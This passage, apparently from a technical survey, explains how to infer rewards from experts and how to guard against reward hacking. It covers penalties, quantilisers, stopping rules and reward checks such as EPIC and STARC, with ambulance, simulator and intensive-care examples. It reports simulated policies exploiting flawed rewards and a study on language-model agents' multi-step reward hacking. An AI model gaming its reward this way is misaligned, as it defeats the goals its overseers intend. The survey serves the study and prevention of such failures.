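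In the ambulance example, the inferred and true rewards have a correlation of 0.975 because the reference policy rarely takes D. For a policy that always takes A, χ² is 0.37, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.22 in true reward, compared with an actual gain of 0.27. For a policy that always takes D, χ² is 9,999, and the penalty is three times the apparent gain. The policy that maximises the expression in square brackets never takes C and takes D on 0.2 per cent of trips, which gives an average true reward of −5.01.

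The Kullback–Leibler penalty is weaker against D than χ² because it grows only with the logarithm of the frequency ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. For example, making D 10,000 times as common gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 9.

The usual penalty for language models also compares only the actions the two policies would take in the same situation, not how often they reach it. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time and still let blood glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a bound like theirs. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

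They tested the penalties with hand-written rewards known to go wrong. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of all traffic, though the aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, they learned to block the slip road so that cars already on the motorway could move freely. In the pandemic simulator, the reward for setting lockdown rules left out their political downsides. In the glucose simulator, the reward gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. The table shows the true reward.

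| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Optimised without a penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulator. With a language model, the two penalties did about equally well (16.94 and 16.81, up from 16.37). All these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and nobody could pick that strength in practice.

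### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the inferred one, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If G is the gain in inferred reward, in standard deviations, the policy maximises

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

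G² is the smallest divergence that can produce a gain of G, so the penalty applies only to divergence beyond that. In the ambulance example, this raises the guaranteed gain of always taking A from 0.22 to 0.26.

Both methods use a network to estimate how often the policies reach each situation. Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained in the earlier method, so that method's policies still sometimes did things the reference policy never did. Liu and colleagues trained their own network for longer.

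In the traffic simulator, the new method's policy improved true reward over the reference policy by 12.70, a quarter less than the 16.91 gained with the earlier penalty, but its worst-case reward was −268 instead of about −19,600. In the pandemic simulator, it did better on both measures. The worst-case figures favour the new method somewhat, since it was trained to maximise worst-case reward.

A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many far-fetched rewards. It recovered nearly all the lost improvement in traffic (16.46) and did best in the pandemic simulator. But its worst case in traffic was about −11,900 if the true reward wasn't such a sum.

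Nobody knows the correlation r in advance, and a poor choice can lead to a worse policy. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in the traffic simulator, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy that beat the reference policy on the true reward. In theory, assuming too low a correlation should only make the policy more cautious, so the failures at 0.1 and 0.2 suggest a problem with the training or the estimated frequencies. One could estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's decisions if someone can supply the true reward for them.

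### Choosing among the better things experts do

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor called the quantiliser. Taylor was worried about programs such as one that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether this causes a crash. A quantiliser ranks the actions the experts might take by inferred reward and keeps the top fraction q, weighting each action by how often the experts choose it. It then picks at random from that fraction, using the same weights.

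The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) implies that a quantiliser is at most 1/q times as likely as the experts to choose any given option. So if the experts' behaviour causes an expected harm of c, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most c/q, however wrong the inferred reward is.

In the ambulance example, taking D does 7 units more harm than taking A. The imitation of the driver takes D once in 10,000 trips, so its expected harm is 0.0007 a trip. With q = 0.01, the expected harm can't exceed 0.07 a trip.

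| q | Trips on D | Average inferred reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.01% | −5.27 | −5.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| 0.01 | 1% | −4.97 | −5.07 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −4.70 | −5.70 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −2.00 | −12.00 |

A q of one half is a good choice here because it removes route C while leaving D very rare. Smaller values raise only the inferred reward.

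The bound is weaker for long sequences of decisions. If the policy separately quantilises each of five decisions in a trip with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. Quantilising whole trips avoids this, but requires comparing whole trips rather than individual decisions.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. It also raises the question of where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. Expert records are an obvious candidate, but a quantiliser usually samples from a learned imitation of the experts, which may do harmful things that no expert would. The bound on the quantiliser's expected harm is then a multiple of the imitation's expected harm, which may be much greater than the experts'.

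### Stopping in time

With the simple training rule above, stopping early has the same effect as adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty, but it is difficult to know when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric explanation of why the true reward rises before it falls. The rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the inferred reward and the true one. Training stops when the angle between the direction in which the policy is moving and the direction of the inferred reward reaches 90° − θ. Until then, the policy's direction is less than 90° from every possible true reward, so the true reward must be rising.

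The rule can forgo a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the next step would be at 65 degrees to the inferred reward. The rule forbids the step because it could be at 95 degrees to the true reward, which would lower the true reward by 0.09 for each unit moved. But if the inferred reward were exactly right, the step would raise the true reward by 0.42 per unit. A policy that imitates consistent experts starts near a corner of the space of policies, so the rule may stop its training almost at once.

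Developers can also limit the optimisation to outcomes within a set horizon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training in which later outcomes never affect the policy, which removes the incentive for elaborate plans that succeed only after the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this training with feedback on whether an overseer approved of each step, and the combination prevented language-model agents from learning some kinds of multi-step reward hacking. The overseer then has to recognise good long-term plans, because the training no longer rewards their results.

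### Staying uncertain about the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that somebody has written down. They treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If w stands for the weights of a possible true reward, the method calculates

P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ is the feature totals from optimising the stated reward in the training environment, β is how good the designer is assumed to be, and Z(w) adjusts for how easily any stated reward would score well under w. One of their approximations amounts to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treating the behaviour that the stated reward produces in training as if it were β expert demonstrations.

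"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The designer forgets about lava, and the training map has none, so any weight on lava fits the evidence equally well. The robot draws a sample of possible rewards and plans for the worst of them, so it goes round the lava. A robot that took the stated reward literally often drove through it.

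The method also worked when the robot had no lava detector and had only 50 numbers describing each square of ground. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and the stated reward depended on those labels. In that case, the method had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that explained behaviour planned from the labels, and work out how uncertain that sum was.

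A robot that plans for the worst case needs a baseline for comparing rewards, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change what a person wants. Without one, an action whose features are all zero scores zero under every possible reward, so the robot will choose it unless another action is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by scoring every plan relative to the average features of the behaviour seen in training.

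For a reward inferred from demonstrations, the Bayesian methods described earlier already supply a distribution over possible rewards. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance over the worst cases),

where λ is now a number between 0 and 1 and the worst cases might be the worst 5 per cent of the distribution. One can measure performance as the improvement on the expert under the same reward, which supplies a natural point of comparison.

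Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that driving through the schoolyard does no harm and a 5 per cent chance that it deserves a penalty of 10. Route D then scores −2.5 on average and −12 in the worst 5 per cent of cases, while A always scores −5. The policy takes A unless λ is above about 0.74. In small simulated problems, varying λ made the policy bolder or more cautious. But a cautious policy only guards against penalties that the distribution includes. If none of its rewards has a term for schoolyards, D scores −2 under all of them, and even the most cautious policy takes D.

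### The price of caution

Suppose the town opens a bypass, route E, that takes four minutes and has no crossings and no schoolyard. It is better than A by 3, the equivalent of six minutes. The imitation of the driver takes E once in 10,000 trips, by accident, just as it took D. With q = 0.01, a quantiliser will take E on 1 per cent of trips and gain 0.03 out of a possible 3. The penalties hold the policy back from E, as they do from D, because the reference policy hardly ever takes either route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot, which plans for the worst, avoids lava but would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

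Caution sacrifices little performance when the improvement means doing reliably what experts already do some of the time, such as dropping route C. A quantiliser achieves that improvement at almost no risk. Caution sacrifices much more when the experts are consistently far from the best policy, as the reference policy was in the pandemic simulator. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting optimisation across the board will significantly reduce performance, and says it is unlikely to be worthwhile. That seems too pessimistic where the experts are good and a mistake could kill someone, but it is probably right for tasks that aim to find something new.

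Routes E and D look the same under both the inferred reward and the record of what experts usually do. If the policy has only these to go on, no setting of q or λ can allow E and exclude D, so telling them apart requires new evidence.

### Correcting the reward during training

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, gets that evidence by asking for judgements about what the optimised policy actually does. The method starts from a flawed reward, again one that somebody wrote by hand, and learns a correction to add to it:

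1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair recordings of this policy with recordings of a reference policy, and ask a judge which of each pair is better.
3. Adjust the correction so that the corrected reward agrees with the judge.
4. Repeat.

In the third step, the method favours leaving the reward unchanged where the original reward already agreed with the judge. Where they disagreed, it favours lowering the reward of the worse recording over raising that of the better one. This suits rewards that are too high for some bad behaviour, as the inferred reward is for D. Both tendencies weaken as training goes on, in case the reward is wrong in some other way.

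If the optimised policy takes D and the judge prefers A, the correction lowers the reward for D. If the policy takes E and the judge approves, the reward doesn't change and the policy can keep taking E. So unlike a fixed penalty, this method allows large departures from expert practice once the judge has approved them. But the policy has to behave badly before the judge can object, which is acceptable in a simulator but perhaps not elsewhere.

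Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, and in a small grid world. In all four, the repaired reward led to a policy that beat the reference policy. The method matched or beat several other methods, including some that learned a reward from scratch and some that added a penalty, though in traffic its lead over all of them was not statistically significant. A random reference policy worked about as well as the usual one, because the reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast. The starting reward mattered more, and in the grid world the method failed to find a near-optimal policy when it began with a random reward.

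The simulated judge compared complete recordings, which could run to 5,760 steps in the glucose simulator, and chose between them by softmax on the true reward. Real doctors would find such comparisons slow and difficult, and they might share a bias that more comparisons would not remove. In the grid world, doubling the judge's softmax temperature, which turns a judge who is right 90 per cent of the time into one who is right 75 per cent of the time, made the results worse.

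The repair can also stop too soon. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with an error-free judge and enough comparisons, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. They also give an example in which the policy beats the reference policy but then never finds a still better option, because every comparison is consistent with the existing reward and so the reward isn't corrected further.

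Finally, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards, for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the extra training did no harm and sometimes helped. In the glucose simulator, the new policy did well at first, but its true reward eventually fell. The judge had only seen what policies did after a certain amount of training, and further training led to behaviour that the judge had never compared. They advise training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.

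## How can an inferred reward be checked against expert judgement?

The repair method at the end of the last section used a judge's comparisons to change a reward. Similar judgements can show whether an inferred reward is fit to use. The least demanding checks need only a few rankings from an expert. The most precise ones need the true reward, so they are mostly limited to simulations. The studies that developed these checks rarely involved working experts and usually used a simulator, a volunteer or one of the researchers instead.

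### Comparing the reward with an expert's rankings

An expert who can't write down a reward can often say which of two recordings is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For each pair the expert has compared, one adds up the reward along both recordings and notes which total is higher. A standard statistic for comparing rankings, Kendall's tau-b, then measures the agreement:

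coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the expert. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose an ambulance supervisor compares five pairs of routes, including the bypass E and the schoolyard shortcut D.

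| Pair | Supervisor prefers | Inferred reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | −5 and −6 | Agree |
| A and C | A | −5 and −6 | Agree |
| A and E | E | −5 and −2 | Agree |
| B and C | B | −6 and −6 | Tie under the reward |
| A and D | A | −5 and −2 | Disagree |

The coefficient is (3 − 1)/√(5 × 4), or about 0.45. If nobody had thought to ask about the schoolyard, the coefficient for the other four pairs would have been 0.87.

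The coefficient also counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The reward still orders five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.67.

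This check doesn't require a true reward. Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged, and so does potential shaping if both recordings in each pair start from the same state. The check may not need many recordings. In a small grid world, the researchers scored 54 rewards using 12 recordings and again using 1,200, and the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83. Using 25 recordings instead of 12 raised the correlation to 0.93. They recommend choosing recordings of very different behaviour, because a narrow selection can miss errors elsewhere.

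The researchers also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two rewards for a simulated agent that had to find food and water. They picked the reward that led to the better policy 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it, and they found the task less demanding when they had it. But the ranking they were supposed to match, attributed to a "domain expert", was made by the researchers, who ranked the recordings by the same score they later used to judge the policies. The study therefore shows that people can use a correct ranking to choose better rewards, but it leaves open whether a real expert would supply one.

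A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), did use human judgements, though the expert was one of the researchers, who compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander. Eleven practitioners then adjusted the eight weights of a reward to match those preferences. All eleven saw the reward's total for each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. With such small groups, the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

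Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues had a computer do the adjusting. Their method, Soft-TAC, maximises a smooth version of the coefficient, which is the average over all pairs of

tanh(α × (total for the preferred recording − total for the other)).

The function tanh squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, and α sets how sharply it does so. They prove that, as α grows without limit, random errors in the expert's answers don't change which reward is best, provided every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A consistent bias can violate this condition. If B is the better route, a driver who picks A over B 73 per cent of the time is wrong more often than right.

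Soft-TAC largely ignores pairs that the reward gets badly wrong, while the usual training method, which T-REX also uses, keeps pushing the reward to correct them. This helped in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers ranked recordings by lap time. The resulting policy's fastest laps averaged 270.7 seconds, against 277.7 with the usual method. However, a badly wrong pair may contain the expert's most important objection. For example, the inferred reward wrongly puts D ahead of A by 3, and with α = 1 the pressure to correct this is about 1 per cent of that for a close pair.

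In three simpler tasks, Soft-TAC did slightly better than the usual method, but none of the differences in the main measure of performance was statistically significant. For a simulated hopping robot, both methods produced policies that scored less than half as much as a policy trained on the true reward. If a reward was trained to raise the coefficient on a set of pairs, an independent check requires new comparisons.

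### Asking a few decisive questions

A collection of recordings may contain nothing that exposes a particular error. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the smallest set of questions that would expose any misaligned robot, much as a driving test is meant to expose any bad driver. They call a policy π ε-value aligned if, from every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε.

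V* is the best value achievable under the human's reward, and V^π is the value the policy achieves under that reward. The policy's regret, V* − V^π, is then at most ε from any starting state.

They assume that the robot acts optimally under its own reward, and that both its reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features. Exact alignment (ε = 0) can then be verified by asking about any one of the following:

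- the weights of the robot's reward
- its reward in enough different states
- the values it assigns to enough states and actions
- its preferences between enough pairs of trajectories

When the thing under test is an inferred reward, a computer can work out all the answers.

To build the test, one takes each state and compares a best action under the human's reward with each action that is worse. The robot's weights w′ must satisfy

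w′ · (feature totals after the best action − feature totals after the worse action) > 0.

If this holds for every such comparison, any policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human. Many of the conditions follow from others, so the test needs only a few of them. For routes A, B and C, where the human's best choice is A, there are just two. With a as the robot's penalty for a minute and b as its penalty for a crossing, A beats B when b > 2a, and A beats C when a > 0. Two questions are therefore enough for the test, though they don't reveal how many minutes a crossing is worth. The strict inequality also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere.

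In a grid world with an island, two questions were enough to check the robot's reward. One tested whether the reward favoured reaching the goal over wandering, and the other whether it favoured dry land over water. In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues inferred a simulated person's preferences from comparisons and used those preferences to generate tests. The best tests correctly classified every reward as aligned or misaligned, and one of them needed only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72 per cent.

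An exact test is impossible if the tester can see only individual actions, because the robot might act differently on its next visit to the same state. A tester might instead be able to build any environment and observe the robot's complete policy there, though nobody can do this with a real city. Two specially designed environments are then enough to check for approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward.

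Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the features are shared. If neither list of features includes schoolyards, a robot can pass both route questions and still take route D as soon as that route appears on the map.

A robot can also ask the human questions. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) imagine someone showing a robot arm how to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell from the demonstrations whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup to think about it.

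The method first uses a language model to remove features that are probably irrelevant to the task. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators who either cared about the feature or ignored it. If the distance to a laptop varies suspiciously widely, for example, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. The method then infers the reward again, using the new demonstrations for the laptop and the old ones for everything else.

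Twelve volunteers tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers had told them all four objectives in advance, so they weren't expressing their own values. On a scale where the full range of the true reward is 1, the explanation improved the result by 0.021. The result worsened by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned. These differences largely disappeared when Merker and colleagues weighted the demonstrations the same way in all three conditions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which feature people were attending to, and the explanation makes it reasonable to assume they were attending to that feature.

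The explanation always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. In practice, the method could pick the wrong one. The method also takes low variation in a feature as a sign that the demonstrators were paying attention to it, so it might miss a feature that never varied because the relevant situation never arose.

### Reading the reward

If a reward has only a few weights, an expert can read them. Someone who sees "0.5 for each minute and 2 for each crossing" might well notice that schoolyards are missing. A neural network has no such list, so researchers have to find out indirectly what affects its output.

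In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how much each part of an image affects a network's output. They trained a network to predict a known reward in a grid world, where an agent earned 1 for reaching a goal in one of two corners. The network received images from before and after each move. The agent covered the goal on reaching it, so only the "before" image showed which corner held the goal. Yet the saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the "after" image.

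Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network was giving a reward whenever no goal was visible. To check, they made images that could never occur in the original task. When they removed the goal, the network gave a reward of about 1. When they added a second goal and the agent reached one of the two, it gave about 0. In an environment where the agent could destroy the goal without reaching it, this reward would favour destroying it.

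The same technique showed that a reward network for the Atari game Seaquest responded mostly to the on-screen score. The reward was still useful without the score, since a policy trained with it hidden earned 540 points, compared with 712 when it was visible. In the grid world with two goals, a policy trained on the odd reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

Saliency maps treat all changes in the reward as equally important, although many have no effect on the best policy. Reading the reward as a list of numbers can mislead in the same way. The courier's shaped reward, which gives 11 for stopping at the depot and −6 for the onward delivery, looks absurd but leads to the right decisions as long as the environment stays the same. An expert would probably reject it, which would be a false alarm in the old environment but a useful warning before a move to a new one. Michaud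 and colleagues also warn that maps that reveal nothing wrong can create a false sense of security. They interpreted the maps themselves and didn't ask experts in the tasks.

A more readable option is to write the reward as a computer program. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model do this from demonstrations:

1. The model sees expert demonstrations and writes several reward programs in Python.
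2. The method tests how well each program separates the experts' states from those visited by a random policy. It shows the model the states that a program scored badly, and the model revises the code.
3. After many revisions, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the best program. The states this policy visits join the non-expert examples, and the process repeats.

The third step gives some protection against overoptimisation because it shows the model what the current reward encourages. With four simulated robots and no description of the task, programs written by two language models led to policies that earned 77 to 98 per cent as much as policies trained on the true reward.

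These results show that the programs work as rewards, but not that experts can find the errors in them. Many doctors and drivers would need a programmer's help to read the code, and even then they would have to notice what was missing as well as what was wrong.

### Comparing it with a known reward

If the true reward is available, one can test the inferred reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much true reward the policy earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* why the result can be misleading. The policy may do badly because its training failed, even though the inferred reward was right. It may also do well with a wrong reward. Suppose a person prefers place X to Y and Y to Z, but the inferred reward ranks them X, Z, Y. The policy correctly goes to X, but if X later closes, it goes to Z, the person's last choice.

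They propose comparing the rewards directly, using a distance called EPIC. EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward r(s,a,s′) with

r(s,a,s′) + average of [β r(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − β r(S,A,S′)].

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. If shaping has raised the reward for arriving in s′, it has also lowered the reward for leaving s′, and the first term in the brackets cancels the two. The distance is then

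√((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen selection of transitions. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward is at most

16 K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − β).

K depends on how well the selected transitions cover what the two optimal policies do. If one in 10,000 selected transitions is route D and the optimised policy always takes it, K is at least 10,000 and the bound is probably useless.

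Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that EPIC lacks a stronger guarantee that matters more in practice. Write J₁ for a policy's expected total of true reward and J₂ for its expected total of inferred reward. They call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for any two rewards and any policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d.

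A sound distance between the inferred and true rewards gives an upper bound on how much true reward we can lose by switching to any policy that scores at least as well on the inferred reward. The bound covers policies whose training stopped early as well as optimal ones. It expresses the loss relative to the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, which is the most we could lose.

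Two rewards can have an EPIC distance close to 0 even when the best policy under one is the worst under the other. Suppose both give a million points for jumping from the ambulance station to the hospital in a single step, which no ambulance can do, but on every real road one reward is the exact opposite of the other. EPIC draws its states independently, so it includes the impossible jump, and the huge shared value makes the two rewards almost perfectly correlated. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but only because the million points make the size of the reward enormous.

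STARC distances avoid this by using the environment's actual transition probabilities. One version picks any fixed policy, computes its values V under the reward in question, and replaces the reward with

average over the possible next states s′ of [r(s,a,s′) − V(s) + β V(s′)].

This removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so rewards for impossible outcomes no longer count. One then rescales both adjusted rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound. They also prove the converse, that a large distance always means some switch of policy could cause a large loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC to within constant factors.

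EPIC deliberately includes impossible transitions because they might become possible in a new environment. A STARC distance is specific to an environment, so one has to recalculate it if the environment changes.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. Distance estimates are less accurate in continuous environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance to the opposite reward was 1.7, so the two distances were in the right order, but their values were unreliable.

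Both distances require a second reward to compare with, and anyone who had the true reward would not need to infer it. They are mainly used in simulations, to find which inference method gets closest to the true reward. When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards inferred by different methods or from different data, and putting more trust in a large cluster of similar ones. But different methods may infer similar rewards from the same experts because they have all picked up the same bias.

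### Training a new policy from scratch

Many methods train a policy and a reward together, and researchers then report how well that policy performs. This can hide a bad reward, because the reward only had to guide that one policy from its current behaviour at each stage of training. GAIL is an extreme case, since its finished discriminator could not be used to train a new policy.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested learned rewards by freezing them and using them to train new policies from scratch. They inferred a reward for the half-cheetah from 2,000 comparisons simulated with a softmax on the true reward. They varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from one million to eight million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training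 made the original policy better but the new policies worse.

McKinney and colleagues suggest that with longer training, most comparisons came from good running. The reward network would then have had few training examples of the change from bad running to good, which a beginner needs to learn. If that is right, rewards inferred from expert demonstrations could have the same problem, since experts rarely perform badly.

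In a second test, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms, so the data contained little about the outer one. When the reward came from a single neural network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Each network tended to give falsely high rewards in different parts of the outer room, and averaging reduced these errors. Averaging wouldn't help with an error that all five networks shared, such as one caused by having no information about schoolyards.

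Training a new policy on the inferred reward is a good test because many people intend to use the reward that way. It takes a lot of computation, and somebody still has to decide whether the new policy behaves well. McKinney and colleagues used the true reward to decide this, but outside a simulation, experts would have to judge.

### Judging the optimised policy

Agreement with experts on familiar cases is weak evidence that an inferred reward will match their judgement on the cases an optimised policy will reach. Tien and colleagues' learned rewards passed that kind of test and still produced bad policies. McKinney and colleagues cite a similar finding for language models by Bai and colleagues (2022), whose reward model predicted people's preferences less accurately for the answers it scored more highly, which are the ones optimisation favours.

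Experts should therefore also judge what the optimised policy does by comparing its behaviour with their own. The policy they judge should be optimised as strongly as the final version, in an environment as close as possible to the real one. The supervisor who never thought to ask about schoolyards would object on seeing an ambulance drive through one. Blocking the option the policy normally chooses also helps, because what it does instead would expose the reward that ranks Z above Y.

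Experts who watch a policy act can miss rare failures. If a policy does something terrible on one trip in 1,000, an expert who watches 100 trips has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. Experts may also notice a problem without identifying its cause. In Merker and colleagues' study, people who watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature it was handling badly.

The experts may also share the bias the check is meant to find. Suppose the supervisor overestimates the danger of crossings as much as the driver does, and ranks A above B, A above C and E above A. The biased reward, with a penalty of 2 for each crossing, has a perfect coefficient of 1. The accurate one, with a penalty of 0.8, puts B above A and has a coefficient of only 0.33, so the check would reject the better reward. More rankings from the same ambulance service wouldn't help, but accident records might, especially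 if the supervisor saw them before ranking the routes.

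## What has happened when rewards were inferred from doctors?

Medicine is a hard test for reward inference. Researchers can risk crashing a model helicopter, but they can't let an untested policy treat patients, so they learn from hospital records and usually evaluate the result on more records. Doctors differ in experience and habits, and hospitals differ in guidelines. Doctors also see things the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks.

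### Ventilators and sedatives

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer what doctors were aiming for when they took patients off ventilators and chose doses of the sedative propofol. They used 707 admissions to intensive care at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from the public database MIMIC-III. They left out patients who died in hospital, so the data could reflect the doctors' efforts to prevent death only indirectly.

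Some measurements were hours apart, so the researchers fitted a curve through each patient's readings and took a value every ten minutes. A value on such a curve can depend partly on a later reading, which the doctor hadn't yet seen.

The researchers first tried Abbeel and Ng's method of matching the experts' feature totals, but it did not converge on a policy. The totals depended on how long patients stayed and how often they went on and off the ventilator, which were affected by factors such as bed shortages. The researchers then switched to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which assumes that doctors choose actions by softmax. Clinicians in Philadelphia had helped to define the terms of the reward, so the researchers had to infer only the seven weights.

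| Term | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Patient remaining off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Being off it with oxygen readings outside the guidelines (penalty) | 0.08 |
| Further time on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Putting the patient back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.02 |

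Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting further time on the ventilator. However, their formula adds the ventilator term instead of subtracting it, which would reward keeping the patient on the machine. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the largest weight, which is on ventilator time, means the opposite of what they say. The smallest weight is also odd, because it implies that doctors hardly mind putting a patient back on the ventilator. A doctor reading the table might have questioned both weights, but Yu and colleagues don't report asking one.

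The only test was how often the resulting policy matched the doctors' choices. On new records it matched them 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 53.5 per cent for a policy trained with seven equal weights. Policies trained with three sets of random weights did much worse (14 to 24 per cent). The records therefore rule out some rewards, but barely distinguish the inferred weights from equal weights, even though the two sets describe quite different priorities.

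Nearly all the disagreement with the doctors was about sedation. The policy matched 99.7 per cent of their ventilator decisions, but few patients go on or off a ventilator in any ten-minute period, so always predicting no change would presumably do about as well. On sedation, it agreed with doctors least often (44.5 per cent) for patients who came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt, and most often (63.4 per cent) for those who had to go on it more than once, which is worrying if the aim is to learn from good treatment. The study does not estimate how patients would have fared under the policy.

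### Inferring a reward for sepsis treatment

In sepsis, an infection causes organs to fail. Doctors give fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they have no agreed rule for the doses. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used records from the same database as Yu's earlier work. The records covered 14,012 patients, of whom 14.5 per cent died. Their policy chose one of five levels of each treatment every hour.

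The reward was a weighted sum of changes in up to six indicators. Four came from the criteria for diagnosing sepsis: blood pressure, two organ failure scores, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when a patient is seriously ill. A separate algorithm picked the other two, blood oxygen and clotting time, because they best predicted death. The Bayesian softmax method inferred the weights while a neural network learned the policy.

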